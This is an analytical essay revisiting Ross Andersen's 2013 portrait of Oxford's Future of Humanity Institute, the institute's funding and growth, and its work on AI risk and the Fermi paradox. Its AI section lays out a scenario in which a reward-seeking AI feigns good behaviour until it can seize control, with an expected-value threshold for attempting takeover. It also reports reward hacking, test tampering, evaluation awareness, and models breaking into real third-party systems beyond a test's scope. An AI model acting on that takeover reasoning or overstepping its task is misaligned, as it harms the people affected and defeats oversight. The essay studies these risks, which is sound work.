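# Ross Andersen's "Omens" (2013) and the later history of the Future of Humanity Institute

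## The essay and the institute it described

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and led it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers studied how humanity might end and what it might become in the long term if it survived. FHI began with a handful of people and had about 40 at its largest. Its staff were early to study several subjects that later became research fields, above all the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

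Ross Andersen's *Omens* (2013) is an early portrait of the institute. The online magazine Aeon, then five months old, published the long essay on 25 February 2013. Andersen was science editor of the Los Angeles Review of Books and a correspondent for The Atlantic at the time. His interests included cosmology and the philosophy of technology, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ross D. Andersen*. In March 2012, Andersen (2012) had interviewed Bostrom about human extinction for The Atlantic, and that December he spent a week with him in Oxford.

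"Omens" quotes six people, mostly Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, a former Google engineer who had recently joined FHI to work on machine intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, another research fellow, remarks once on the small difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. Robin Hanson, a research associate whom Andersen met over lunch in Washington before the trip, suggests reasons why the galaxy looks empty, and the moral philosopher Toby Ord weighs human extinction against poverty. Anders Sandberg, who would write the institute's final report eleven years later, speaks briefly about how much of the universe humans could settle.

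These people shared an interest in existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would permanently and drastically cut off its potential to develop in a desirable way. The definition covers four outcomes. Humanity might die out, survive but never reach technological maturity, reach it in an irreparably bad form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin everything. Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. He had told Andersen in the Atlantic interview that an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, giving the example of a worldwide dictatorship so good at surveillance that, unlike earlier tyrannies, it never fell. In *Omens*, Andersen mostly writes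 as though existential risk and extinction were the same thing.

Superintelligence, Dewey's specialty, means a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence is a weaker notion, which Andersen describes as a system that, like a human brain, can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. One route from general intelligence to superintelligence is an "intelligence explosion", a speculative event in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and quickly becomes far more capable. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) put this event at the centre of Bostrom's worries.

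### From the Megalosaurus to the "time limit"

Andersen opens with a piece of fossil femur, weighing more than 20 pounds, that the Oxford professor Robert Plot examined in 1676. Plot thought it came from a giant human killed in the biblical Flood, but it belonged to a Megalosaurus. Andersen remarks that Plot still had the right general idea despite mistaking the species, since a catastrophe had wiped out a whole kind of creature. Andersen met Bostrom at the university's natural history museum, where a Megalosaurus skeleton stands behind glass.

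Bostrom is not very worried about natural hazards, even though 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Andersen explains that the Sun is travelling through a thinly populated part of the galaxy, where no nearby star is likely to explode. Astronomers track asteroids, and Bostrom expects that a large one on a collision course would prompt "an all-out Manhattan project" to deflect it. Andersen writes that the Toba eruption left only a few thousand breeding pairs of humans some 70,000 years ago, but people today are far more numerous and more widely spread.

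Bostrom gives the general argument behind this in his paper of the same year. Humanity has survived natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. If natural risks had a 1 per cent chance of exterminating humanity each century, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. At 0.1 per cent per century, it would be about 14 per cent, so the track record alone cannot rule out a risk of that size. Bostrom therefore adds evidence from scientific models and from data on how often impacts of various sizes occur.

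Andersen leaves out a bias that FHI researchers had already published on. Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his Final Report on the institute, recalls a 2010 paper that named this bias the "anthropic shadow". He also describes later work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, who used palaeontological evidence to put an upper bound on the natural extinction rate, with such selection effects in mind, and made a strong case that human-made risk is higher. The view that natural hazards pose relatively little risk seems to have held up well.

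Bostrom told Andersen that even if a ruined civilisation needed 100,000 years to recover, "that would be a brief pause on cosmic time scales". The remark sounds odd without his full definition of existential risk, under which a collapse counts only if civilisation never recovers. Because the potential survives, 100,000 years of ruin would not be an existential catastrophe by this definition, though most people would call it one. Recovery might fail, he suggested, because a civilisation may need easily accessible fuel to get started, and this one is burning through it.

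Human technology is different, because humanity has no record of surviving technologies that have not been built yet. Andersen starts with nuclear weapons and is not very worried about them, at least as a threat to the whole species. The arsenals could incinerate every dense population centre but could not target every person, so the remaining extinction risk is nuclear winter, the crop-killing cold that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere. He doubts that enough soot would get that high, because little of the smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires did, even though they burned 6 million barrels a day for ten months.

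Biological weapons worry him more, because small and unsophisticated groups may become able to enhance pathogens or invent new ones, and the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway had already looked for Ebola. His other biological example, a logging company whose synthetic bacteria mutate and ruin the entire planet's soil, is much weaker because he attributes it to nobody and offers no evidence for it.

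The rest of the essay covers risks for which there is less evidence, and does so at greater length. Bostrom conceded in his paper that most of the risk over the next century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability. He wrote that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for the century at 10 to 20 per cent, and that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgment. People who choose to examine the question are also not a random sample. *Omens* gives the most space to AI. Bostrom's chapter on it had grown too large for the book he was writing, and Dewey explains how a machine built only to answer questions could still act against its makers. Andersen then discusses the absence of any sign of other civilizations in the galaxy, and Bostrom's hope that NASA's Curiosity rover would find no trace of life on Mars.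 He turns last to Ord, who is undecided whether extinction matters more than global poverty.

The essay ends back at the museum, where Andersen asks Bostrom how he came to study such a morbid subject. Bostrom answers that as a younger man he cared about the traditional philosophical questions, such as the nature of being and the good life. He says he learned that "philosophy has a time limit" when he realized that some of these questions have been around for thousands of years and will probably not be solved in the next ten.

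Readers liked the essay. The Future of Humanity Institute posted a notice calling it "very popular", and kottke.org's *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* described its AI passage as the most harrowing thing the blog's author had read in months. In December, Yong (2013) put it among his 15 best of the year in *Top Science Longreads of 2013*. Paul Gilster's *Bostrom* (2013), posted on Centauri Dreams two days after the essay's publication, set the AI material aside to discuss the empty galaxy. Quartz's list-form summary, *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct that never occurred to you*, attributed some of Dewey's words to Bostrom.

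### A "cushy gig"

Andersen says less about the institute as a workplace, and what he says is flattering. Bostrom "has a cushy gig, so far as academics go," with no teaching and wide latitude to pursue the questions he considers crucial. Dewey's hiring sounds similarly informal. He wrote a paper in his spare time at Google, sent it to Bostrom unasked, and had a job at FHI a year later. Andersen finds Oxford, with its gothic spires, "a strange choice" for a futuristic think tank that would seem more at home in Silicon Valley or Shanghai, but Bostrom shrugged when asked about the atmosphere.

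In "Omens", Andersen talks to people in a museum, in a seventeenth-century coffee house, on the old streets and over dinner. He meets Ord in Ord's office at FHI but never describes the building.

Tom Ough describes the institute's offices in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, his history published in November 2024. They were in Littlegate House, an ugly block near some beautiful college quadrangles. It had so few windows that Jaan Tallinn, an occasional visitor, is said to have joked about the computing power this would save anyone who wanted to simulate the place. Sandberg, who worked there for some fifteen years, allows that it was "not the most inspiring architecture" but enjoyed the view of Pembroke College's garden. Ough writes that "it wasn't exactly a plush gig" for the staff, who were on temporary contracts.

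Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he learned from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that the computing entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund future-minded research at the university. No one had compared Oxford with Shanghai as a site for the institute. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, he also captivated Martin at a donors' dinner, but Ough (2025) could report this only second-hand in *The Misfit Prodigy*, because Martin had died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembered which dinner was which. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it funded FHI for three years.

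Sandberg thinks the most surprising thing about the institute is that it ever started. Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007.

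FHI did some of this work to pay the bills. Its first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford team took the part on improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. According to Sandberg, the staff produced the "deliverables" that the grant required and used the project as cover to pursue the questions they really cared about. The subject was still close to their interests. But in an online comment that Sandberg reproduces, someone at FHI explained that a shortage of unrestricted money forced the institute to chase academic grants and therefore do less relevant work, and worried that private donors would then hold that work against it.

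How poor was it? Sandberg gives these figures for the years up to 2016:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
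| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

By his reckoning, 60 per cent of the money from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The list cannot be complete, since it omits the EU project and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Its first row works out at under £200,000 a year.

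The second row partly reconciles Andersen's account with Sandberg's. The new programme began in 2011, and from 2012 its funding brought in about £400,000 a year, twice the old rate. Around 2011 FHI also moved downstairs in Littlegate House to a bigger set of rooms, with a central one that Sandberg insisted on lining with whiteboards. So Andersen arrived at the end of the first comfortable year. He was also describing the director's job, and Bostrom saw management as shielding his researchers from as many distractions as he could. Ough confirms that they did not have to teach either, and that the pressure to publish in the traditional way fell over time. "Cushy" is a fair description of Bostrom's job in December 2012, though it would have been an odd word for a junior researcher's in 2007.

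FHI continued to take on work to help pay its bills. In 2013, just after Andersen's visit, Amlin began funding research into whether one shared error could bring down many insurers at once, much as happened to the banks in 2007 and 2008, if the whole industry relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe. FHI's researchers worked on this until 2015 and produced a scoring system for such risk. Sandberg found the subject fascinating, according to Ough, but concedes in the Final Report that it was "not a natural fit". FHI later handed the work on.

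Andersen could not have foreseen Amlin, but he could have sought opinions from outside FHI's circle, to which everyone he quotes belonged. No outside AI researcher assesses Dewey's scenario, and no outside philosopher disputes Bostrom's ranking of moral priorities. Outsiders were not hard to find, since that same December FHI hosted a conference on the impacts of artificial general intelligence, alongside a technical meeting on how to build it. An essay of this kind need not stage a debate, but a reader of *Omens* cannot tell which of the institute's views were controversial, or with whom.

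"Omens" does not mention the Faculty of Philosophy, the Oxford department to which FHI belonged. Faculty staff had interviewed Sandberg for his job in 2005. He recalls that faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and that candidates had to present work those members could understand. Bostrom could choose his questions freely, but he needed other people's agreement to hire anyone to work on them.

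## The warning about artificial intelligence and the growth that followed

Bostrom did get agreement to hire Daniel Dewey. According to Sandberg, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 as technical researchers on AI safety. Dewey supplied the central argument of Andersen's essay, which is about a machine built only to answer questions. Bostrom calls such a machine an Oracle AI.

Dewey told the story with a flying car and a nanofactory. Without them, his argument in *Omens* has four steps:

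1. The makers train the system by reward. Someone presses a button whenever it gets an engineering problem right, and its goal is to collect as many presses as possible "over the entire future".
2. Button presses are not what the makers want. They want right answers, and a right answer is only one way of getting the button pressed.
3. While the system is weak, good behaviour is its best way of getting presses. People find it helpful, use it more and give it more information about the world.
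4. Once it has a decisive advantage, meaning enough power that nobody can stop it, it no longer needs anyone's approval. It gets more presses by seizing the button and removing whatever might interfere, including people.

The warning relies on two ideas that FHI researchers were writing up at about the same time, and it does not require an AI to be malicious or to turn against people. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so an intelligent system is not necessarily a decent one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching them off, as steps toward those goals.

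Suppose a machine that values only button presses would earn B presses in all for good behaviour, T for successfully seizing control, and none for a failed attempt, because its makers would shut it down. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth p × T presses on average, so the machine should try as soon as p is greater than B/T. If good behaviour would earn a million presses and seizing control a trillion, any chance better than one in a million would be enough. The machine would wait for a decisive advantage only if waiting improved its odds with little downside. Dewey could reply that it does, since people keep feeding the machine information and it has eternity ahead of it. But a system that expects its makers to replace it next year has little reason to wait. The argument therefore implies some early and clumsy attempts as well as a long period of good behaviour.

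### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning. They score each attempt and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score plays the role of Dewey's button, but a model trained this way may not have it as a *goal*. Training might equally leave the model with a habit of writing good code and no goal involving scores. Dewey stipulated the goal, and none of the experiments below shows a model trying to maximise its reward over the indefinite future.

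His claim that the reward differs from what the makers want has much better support. Researchers call the result reward hacking. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of coding models that subtly alter the tests meant to check their code. It traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers first trained models on mathematics and coding tasks in a clean environment. They then trained others with a planted loophole, such as a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer, until these scored higher than the clean models. The researchers counted a response as hacking if it earned the reward with the loophole open but failed with it closed. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to copy the hint and failed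 when the hint was removed or replaced. Because the researchers created these conditions deliberately, the experiment shows that models can learn to cheat, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

The button itself can be faulty. In much of this training, the scores come from a second model, called a reward model. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and one that games the grader, covering 13 patterns of gaming. All eight failed severely on particular patterns. The paper also offers a partial repair, which edits the part of the reward model that produces the score so that it responds less to features associated with gaming. This made the reward models more robust without retraining them.

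Relying on human graders is not safe either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. This finding is the closest to Dewey's story, in which a person presses the button.

It is much harder to find out whether a system is behaving well *because* it is weak. A safe system would give the same test results as one that is waiting until it is stronger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists two relevant limitations of its assessment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than it believes.

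The models in the best-known incidents of 2026 do not seem to have been biding their time. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found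 no other case as bad.

People disagree about what the break-ins mean. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration explained them better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from that letter, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). I would not rely much on the break-ins as evidence for Dewey's argument.

 The models were after a test answer rather than control, and they misbehaved where testers could catch them.

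No system has yet had a decisive advantage, so nobody has been able to test what one would do with it. Evaluators can only estimate how far today's models are from having one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

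METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, reviewed that assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar view about the danger of automated research by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found the company's own evidence inadequate, but accepted that the risk was very low because other evidence showed the model was incapable of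 such research.

This is limited reassurance, because Dewey expected weak systems to do little harm, and so does anyone who thinks he was wrong. The systems may also not stay weak. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

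### Drexler's objection

One objection to Dewey's picture came from inside FHI. Eric Drexler, best known as a pioneer of nanotechnology, joined the institute in 2011 and published *Reframing Superintelligence* there in 2019. He criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, a system that pursues goals of its own, and argued that many situations don't require one. An economy of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a particular kind of work, could deliver much of what people want from superintelligence without some of the risks of an agent. He also thought this was closer to what engineers and companies would want to build.

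If Drexler is right, Dewey's argument fails at its first step, because there need not be a single system that pursues button presses for the rest of time. Sandberg thinks Drexler's report, written just before the boom in large language models, anticipated much of what followed. That seems fair up to a point, since companies do sell language models as services that perform the task a customer requests, such as a translation.

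But companies have also turned out to want agents. SiliconANGLE reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. This makes Drexler's expectation about corporate practice look less plausible. It does not refute his claim about what is *necessary*, because the popularity of agents does not prove that useful AI has to work that way.

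The Mythos 5 tests count against the idea that an agent with a narrow job is just a service, and so is safe in the way Drexler hoped. The model had a very limited task, to retrieve one piece of data from one simulated network, and in nine runs it still took actions outside that task. But exceeding the limits of a task is far less than what Dewey's machine does, which is plan across the whole future. The agents of 2026 fall somewhere between Drexler's services and Dewey's machine, and neither man's argument fits them well.

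### Ten Einsteins

Andersen was cautious about when any of this might happen. In the late 1950s, he recalled, the field's leading figures had boasted that computers would soon prove new theorems and beat chess grandmasters, but a long AI winter followed. He wrote that computer science could still be "10 paradigm-shifting insights away" from artificial general intelligence, and that each might take an Einstein.

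Andersen asked Dewey about a recent breakthrough in deep learning by Geoffrey Hinton's team at Toronto. Dewey called research in those areas important but said that "the really impressive stuff" was hidden away in AI journals. His example was a program from the University of Alberta that had learned to play a three-dimensional version of Pac-Man. It had a view from inside the maze, was not given the rules, and was punished whenever a ghost caught it. Dewey saw "little sparkles of generality" in this.

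In hindsight, the journalist had picked the better sign of what was coming. Deep learning produced the language models of the 2020s. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the Pac-Man example, became part of their training, but it was applied to deep networks. Sandberg notes that the progress of the 2010s surprised even people in the field.

By the autumn of 2026 AI was doing some of the work that Andersen had reserved for Einsteins. According to the criticisms of Anthropic that Mowshowitz lists, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and leading a task under human supervision is not the same as having a paradigm-shifting insight. METR also saw Mythos 5 misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Andersen had written only that the field *could* be ten insights away, so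 it is hard to call him wrong, but a reader in 2013 would have expected a much longer wait.

FHI tried to base its AI timelines on more than guesswork. Bostrom had predicted in a 1997 paper that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. The institute later pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts. According to Sandberg, these found little consensus and gave good reason to doubt the accuracy of the experts' forecasts. Later surveys have typically given shorter timelines.

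### From one chapter to 40 staff

Dewey told Andersen that people think of AI as something on the scale of "a new kind of plastic, or a new power plant" and do not see how transformative it could be. But he was unsure whether it was the biggest risk ahead, and called the idea "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". The institute had already turned towards AI as a main research topic, a change Sandberg dates to January 2011, when FHI held its first conference on the subject. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind.

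Andersen and Sandberg give different dates for when Bostrom began his book. In *Omens*, Andersen writes that Bostrom started assembling notes for a survey of existential risks "early last year", meaning early 2012, and that the AI chapter outgrew it after a few months. Sandberg says that Bostrom started in 2009 and that participants at the same conference received an early manuscript of the AI book in January 2011. Sandberg is more likely to be right. He was writing long afterwards, but he ties the manuscript to a dated event a year before Andersen has Bostrom starting. Andersen quotes Bostrom on how the chapter grew but gives the date in his own words, so he may have misunderstood which stage of the work Bostrom meant.

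The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and became a New York Times bestseller. An AI study group at FHI had discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science, so FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences. They worked, for instance, on "corrigible" systems, which would let people correct them or shut them down, and on ways for a machine to learn human values by observing what people do.

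After the book was published, FHI won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council for work on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with similar aims, became its most important funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what James Martin's school had provided between 2006 and 2012, and about three times all the income Sandberg listed up to 2016. The donation behind it was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

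FHI could now hire people to work on the questions it cared about, and people could set up their own groups inside it with wide autonomy. It added a biosafety team, scholarships for doctoral students, and a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years at the institute. Sandberg explains that applicants for ordinary posts had often seemed too narrow, so FHI decided to train people itself. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. Desks filled every available space in Littlegate House, and research meetings had more people than seats.

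Yet a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and, from 2020, its hiring freeze. Bostrom's institute, which had been short of money in its early years, now had funds it could not use to hire researchers.

The largest team to come out of this growth worked more on politics and institutions than on technology. Even a complete technical solution to AI safety might not help if developers had reasons not to use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between AI projects that must trade safety against speed, and found that a winner-takes-all prize could push them to favour speed. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to establish its Governance of AI Program. The institute's work in this area included a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities that year, and a proposal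 for a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them only to private companies.

Dafoe's programme grew larger than any other team at FHI. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. He considers it one of the leading institutions in its field, and although he is hardly a neutral judge of an FHI offshoot, the centre did outlast FHI.

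## Life on Mars, distant galaxies and future generations

FHI also worked on questions far removed from AI policy. Andersen took his title from one of them, which also explains why Bostrom wanted the Curiosity rover to find nothing alive on Mars. Bostrom had already written in a magazine article, *Where Are They?* (2008), that even traces of extinct bacteria there would be "a bad omen for the future of the human race".

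### Why Bostrom wanted a dead Mars

The reasoning comes from Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argued that because nearby space looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of producing a civilisation that expands and lasts. Bostrom's version has five steps:

1. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. Many have planets, and many of these solar systems are much older than ours.
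2. A civilisation that could build self-copying probes could settle the whole galaxy quickly. Bostrom estimates a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or twenty million at a hundredth.
3. Nobody has seen any sign of such a civilisation.
4. So one or more of the steps from a lifeless planet to a visible, spreading civilisation must be extremely improbable. This is the Great Filter.
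5. The filter may be behind us, for instance at the origin of life, or ahead of us. If it is ahead, almost every species at our stage fails to get much further, and we have no reason to expect better luck.

The fourth step does not quite follow from the third, since aliens might exist but stay at home. Bostrom replies that a single civilisation that expanded would be enough to fill the galaxy. He admits he cannot rule out a galaxy full of civilisations that are all hiding from us, but finds it implausible.

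To work out where the filter might be if it is behind us, Bostrom looks for steps that happened only once on Earth, and only after a long wait. Sight and flight each evolved several times, so they are poor candidates. Complex cells, which have a nucleus, are a good candidate because they seem to have evolved only once, some 1.8 billion years after simpler cells. The origin of life is another.

A filter ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation. Asteroids wouldn't, because some civilisations would get lucky. Bostrom suspects a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and almost none survives. His list of existential risks includes superintelligence with destructive goals, but Dewey's machine would make a poor filter. It would outlive its makers and might well spread into space to protect its button, and astronomers elsewhere could see the results. Such machines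 therefore don't explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, however likely someone is to build one on Earth.

Bostrom treats the filter as a matter of probability, and if it is behind us, humanity has already got through it, so Andersen's word "insurmountable" is too strong. Mars matters because if life started separately on two planets in one solar system, it probably starts easily, and the origin of life is no longer a good candidate for the filter.

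Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that, before looking at Mars, we think an early filter and a late one equally likely. Suppose also that the chance that life arose independently on Mars is 0.02 if the filter is early and 0.2 if it is late. The first figure is not zero because the improbable step might come after simple life. The probability of Martian life and an early filter is then 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, and the probability of Martian life and a late filter is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Finding such life would therefore raise the probability of a late filter from 50 per cent to 0.1/0.11, or about 91 per cent.

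Learning that Mars had always been sterile would lower it only to about 45 per cent. A sterile Mars was likely under both hypotheses, so that discovery would reassure us much less than evidence of life there would alarm us.

More complex life would be worse news, because it would rule out more of our past evolutionary steps as the obstacle that keeps life from spreading through the galaxy. Bostrom thought a fossil vertebrate would be the worst news ever to appear on a newspaper's front page. He did not conclude that scientists should stop looking, and Hanson, who called evidence of extraterrestrials "likely bad (though valuable) news", wanted people to seek it.

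The argument about simple life works only if that life arose independently of Earth's. Impacts have knocked rocks off Mars that later landed on Earth, and microbes might conceivably have travelled the same way in either direction. If life began once and then spread, we would learn nothing new from Martian microbes about how easily it begins. A genetic system unlike ours would be good evidence of a separate origin. A Martian vertebrate would be bad news even if it shared our microbial ancestors, because the later evolutionary steps would still have happened twice.

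Nobody has confirmed life on Mars. Andersen describes Curiosity as searching for signs of past life, though NASA built it mainly to find out whether the planet had ever been habitable. The most interesting rock so far is one that a later rover, Perseverance, sampled in an ancient river valley. In September 2025 NASA announced that the sample contained a potential biosignature, a feature that life might have produced. The rock has spots containing iron minerals that microbes on Earth can make, but chemistry without life can make them too. The sample is still on Mars, so scientists cannot yet run the laboratory tests that might settle the question. Even if microbes did make the spots, the minerals alone would not show that those microbes originated separately from life on Earth.

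### Ranges instead of guesses

By 2018, three FHI researchers had concluded that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations needed much less explaining. The puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is that such a large galaxy ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and the time for which a civilisation remains detectable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) objected to entering a single best guess for each factor as though its value were certain.

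"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single best guesses can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them and repeat this many times, 21.45 per cent of the simulated galaxies have no civilisations.

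The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up, and the median is only about nine. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, a possibility that single best guesses do not show.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this for the real equation in two ways. They recombined other researchers' published guesses for each factor, and they also drew up their own ranges. The table shows the resulting probabilities that we are alone.

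| Method | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Recombining published guesses | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after taking account of the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The range in the last row is so wide because people disagree about what counts as silence. Failing to detect radio signals from nearby stars barely changes the estimate. If we assume that any long-lived civilisation would have settled our part of the galaxy by now, the absence of one here is far stronger evidence.

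The result depends mostly on one factor, the rate at which life begins. The authors give this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude because nobody knows how the first self-copying molecules formed. They chose a middle value of one origin per habitable planet to make their own case harder. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published guess, they found a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

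When we learn that the sky is empty, we should mostly lower our estimates of the factors we knew least about. In their model, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most half. An empty sky is therefore only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. Sandberg writes in the Final Report that the Great Filter now bites "less severely".

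In the Martian example, the revision lowers the starting probability of a late filter. If we start at 5 per cent instead of 50, the same discovery raises the probability to about 34 per cent instead of 91. The discovery is still bad news, because it multiplies the odds of a late filter by ten whatever the starting probability.

The revised argument also depends on our ignorance. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. The origin of life is the step where one observation could teach us most. Finding independent life on Mars might remove much of the uncertainty at once, by ruling out the possibility that life almost never begins. So Bostrom's omen survives conditionally, since the empty sky is not much of a warning today but could become one. This is probably why the Final Report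 also recommends a "more diligent search for independently evolved life in the solar system", though Sandberg does not say so.

Other work by FHI researchers and associates made a fairly empty universe seem less strange. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued that intelligent life is probably rare, based on the timing of the major evolutionary steps on Earth. Hanson and three co-authors proposed that expanding civilisations exist and that the universe is about halfway from unsettled to settled.

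### A third of the visible universe?

Andersen writes that Sandberg told him humans might colonise a third of the now-visible universe before dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, carried the rest out of reach. Andersen adds that this would give them 100 billion galaxies.

A preprint of Sandberg's own paper on the subject, dated fifteen days after the essay, gives a much lower figure. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might reach every galaxy within its range. It would take Mercury apart and turn the material into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so taking the planet apart would take only about 31 years. The collectors would then power launchers that fired probes, each carrying a self-copying machine of about 30 grams, straight at distant galaxies. The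 launches would need only six hours of the Sun's output.

The 30 grams is an optimistic figure. "Eternity in Six Hours" defends it by noting that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, a large solar-powered structure. With a 500-ton machine, the paper's upper limit, the six hours become 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

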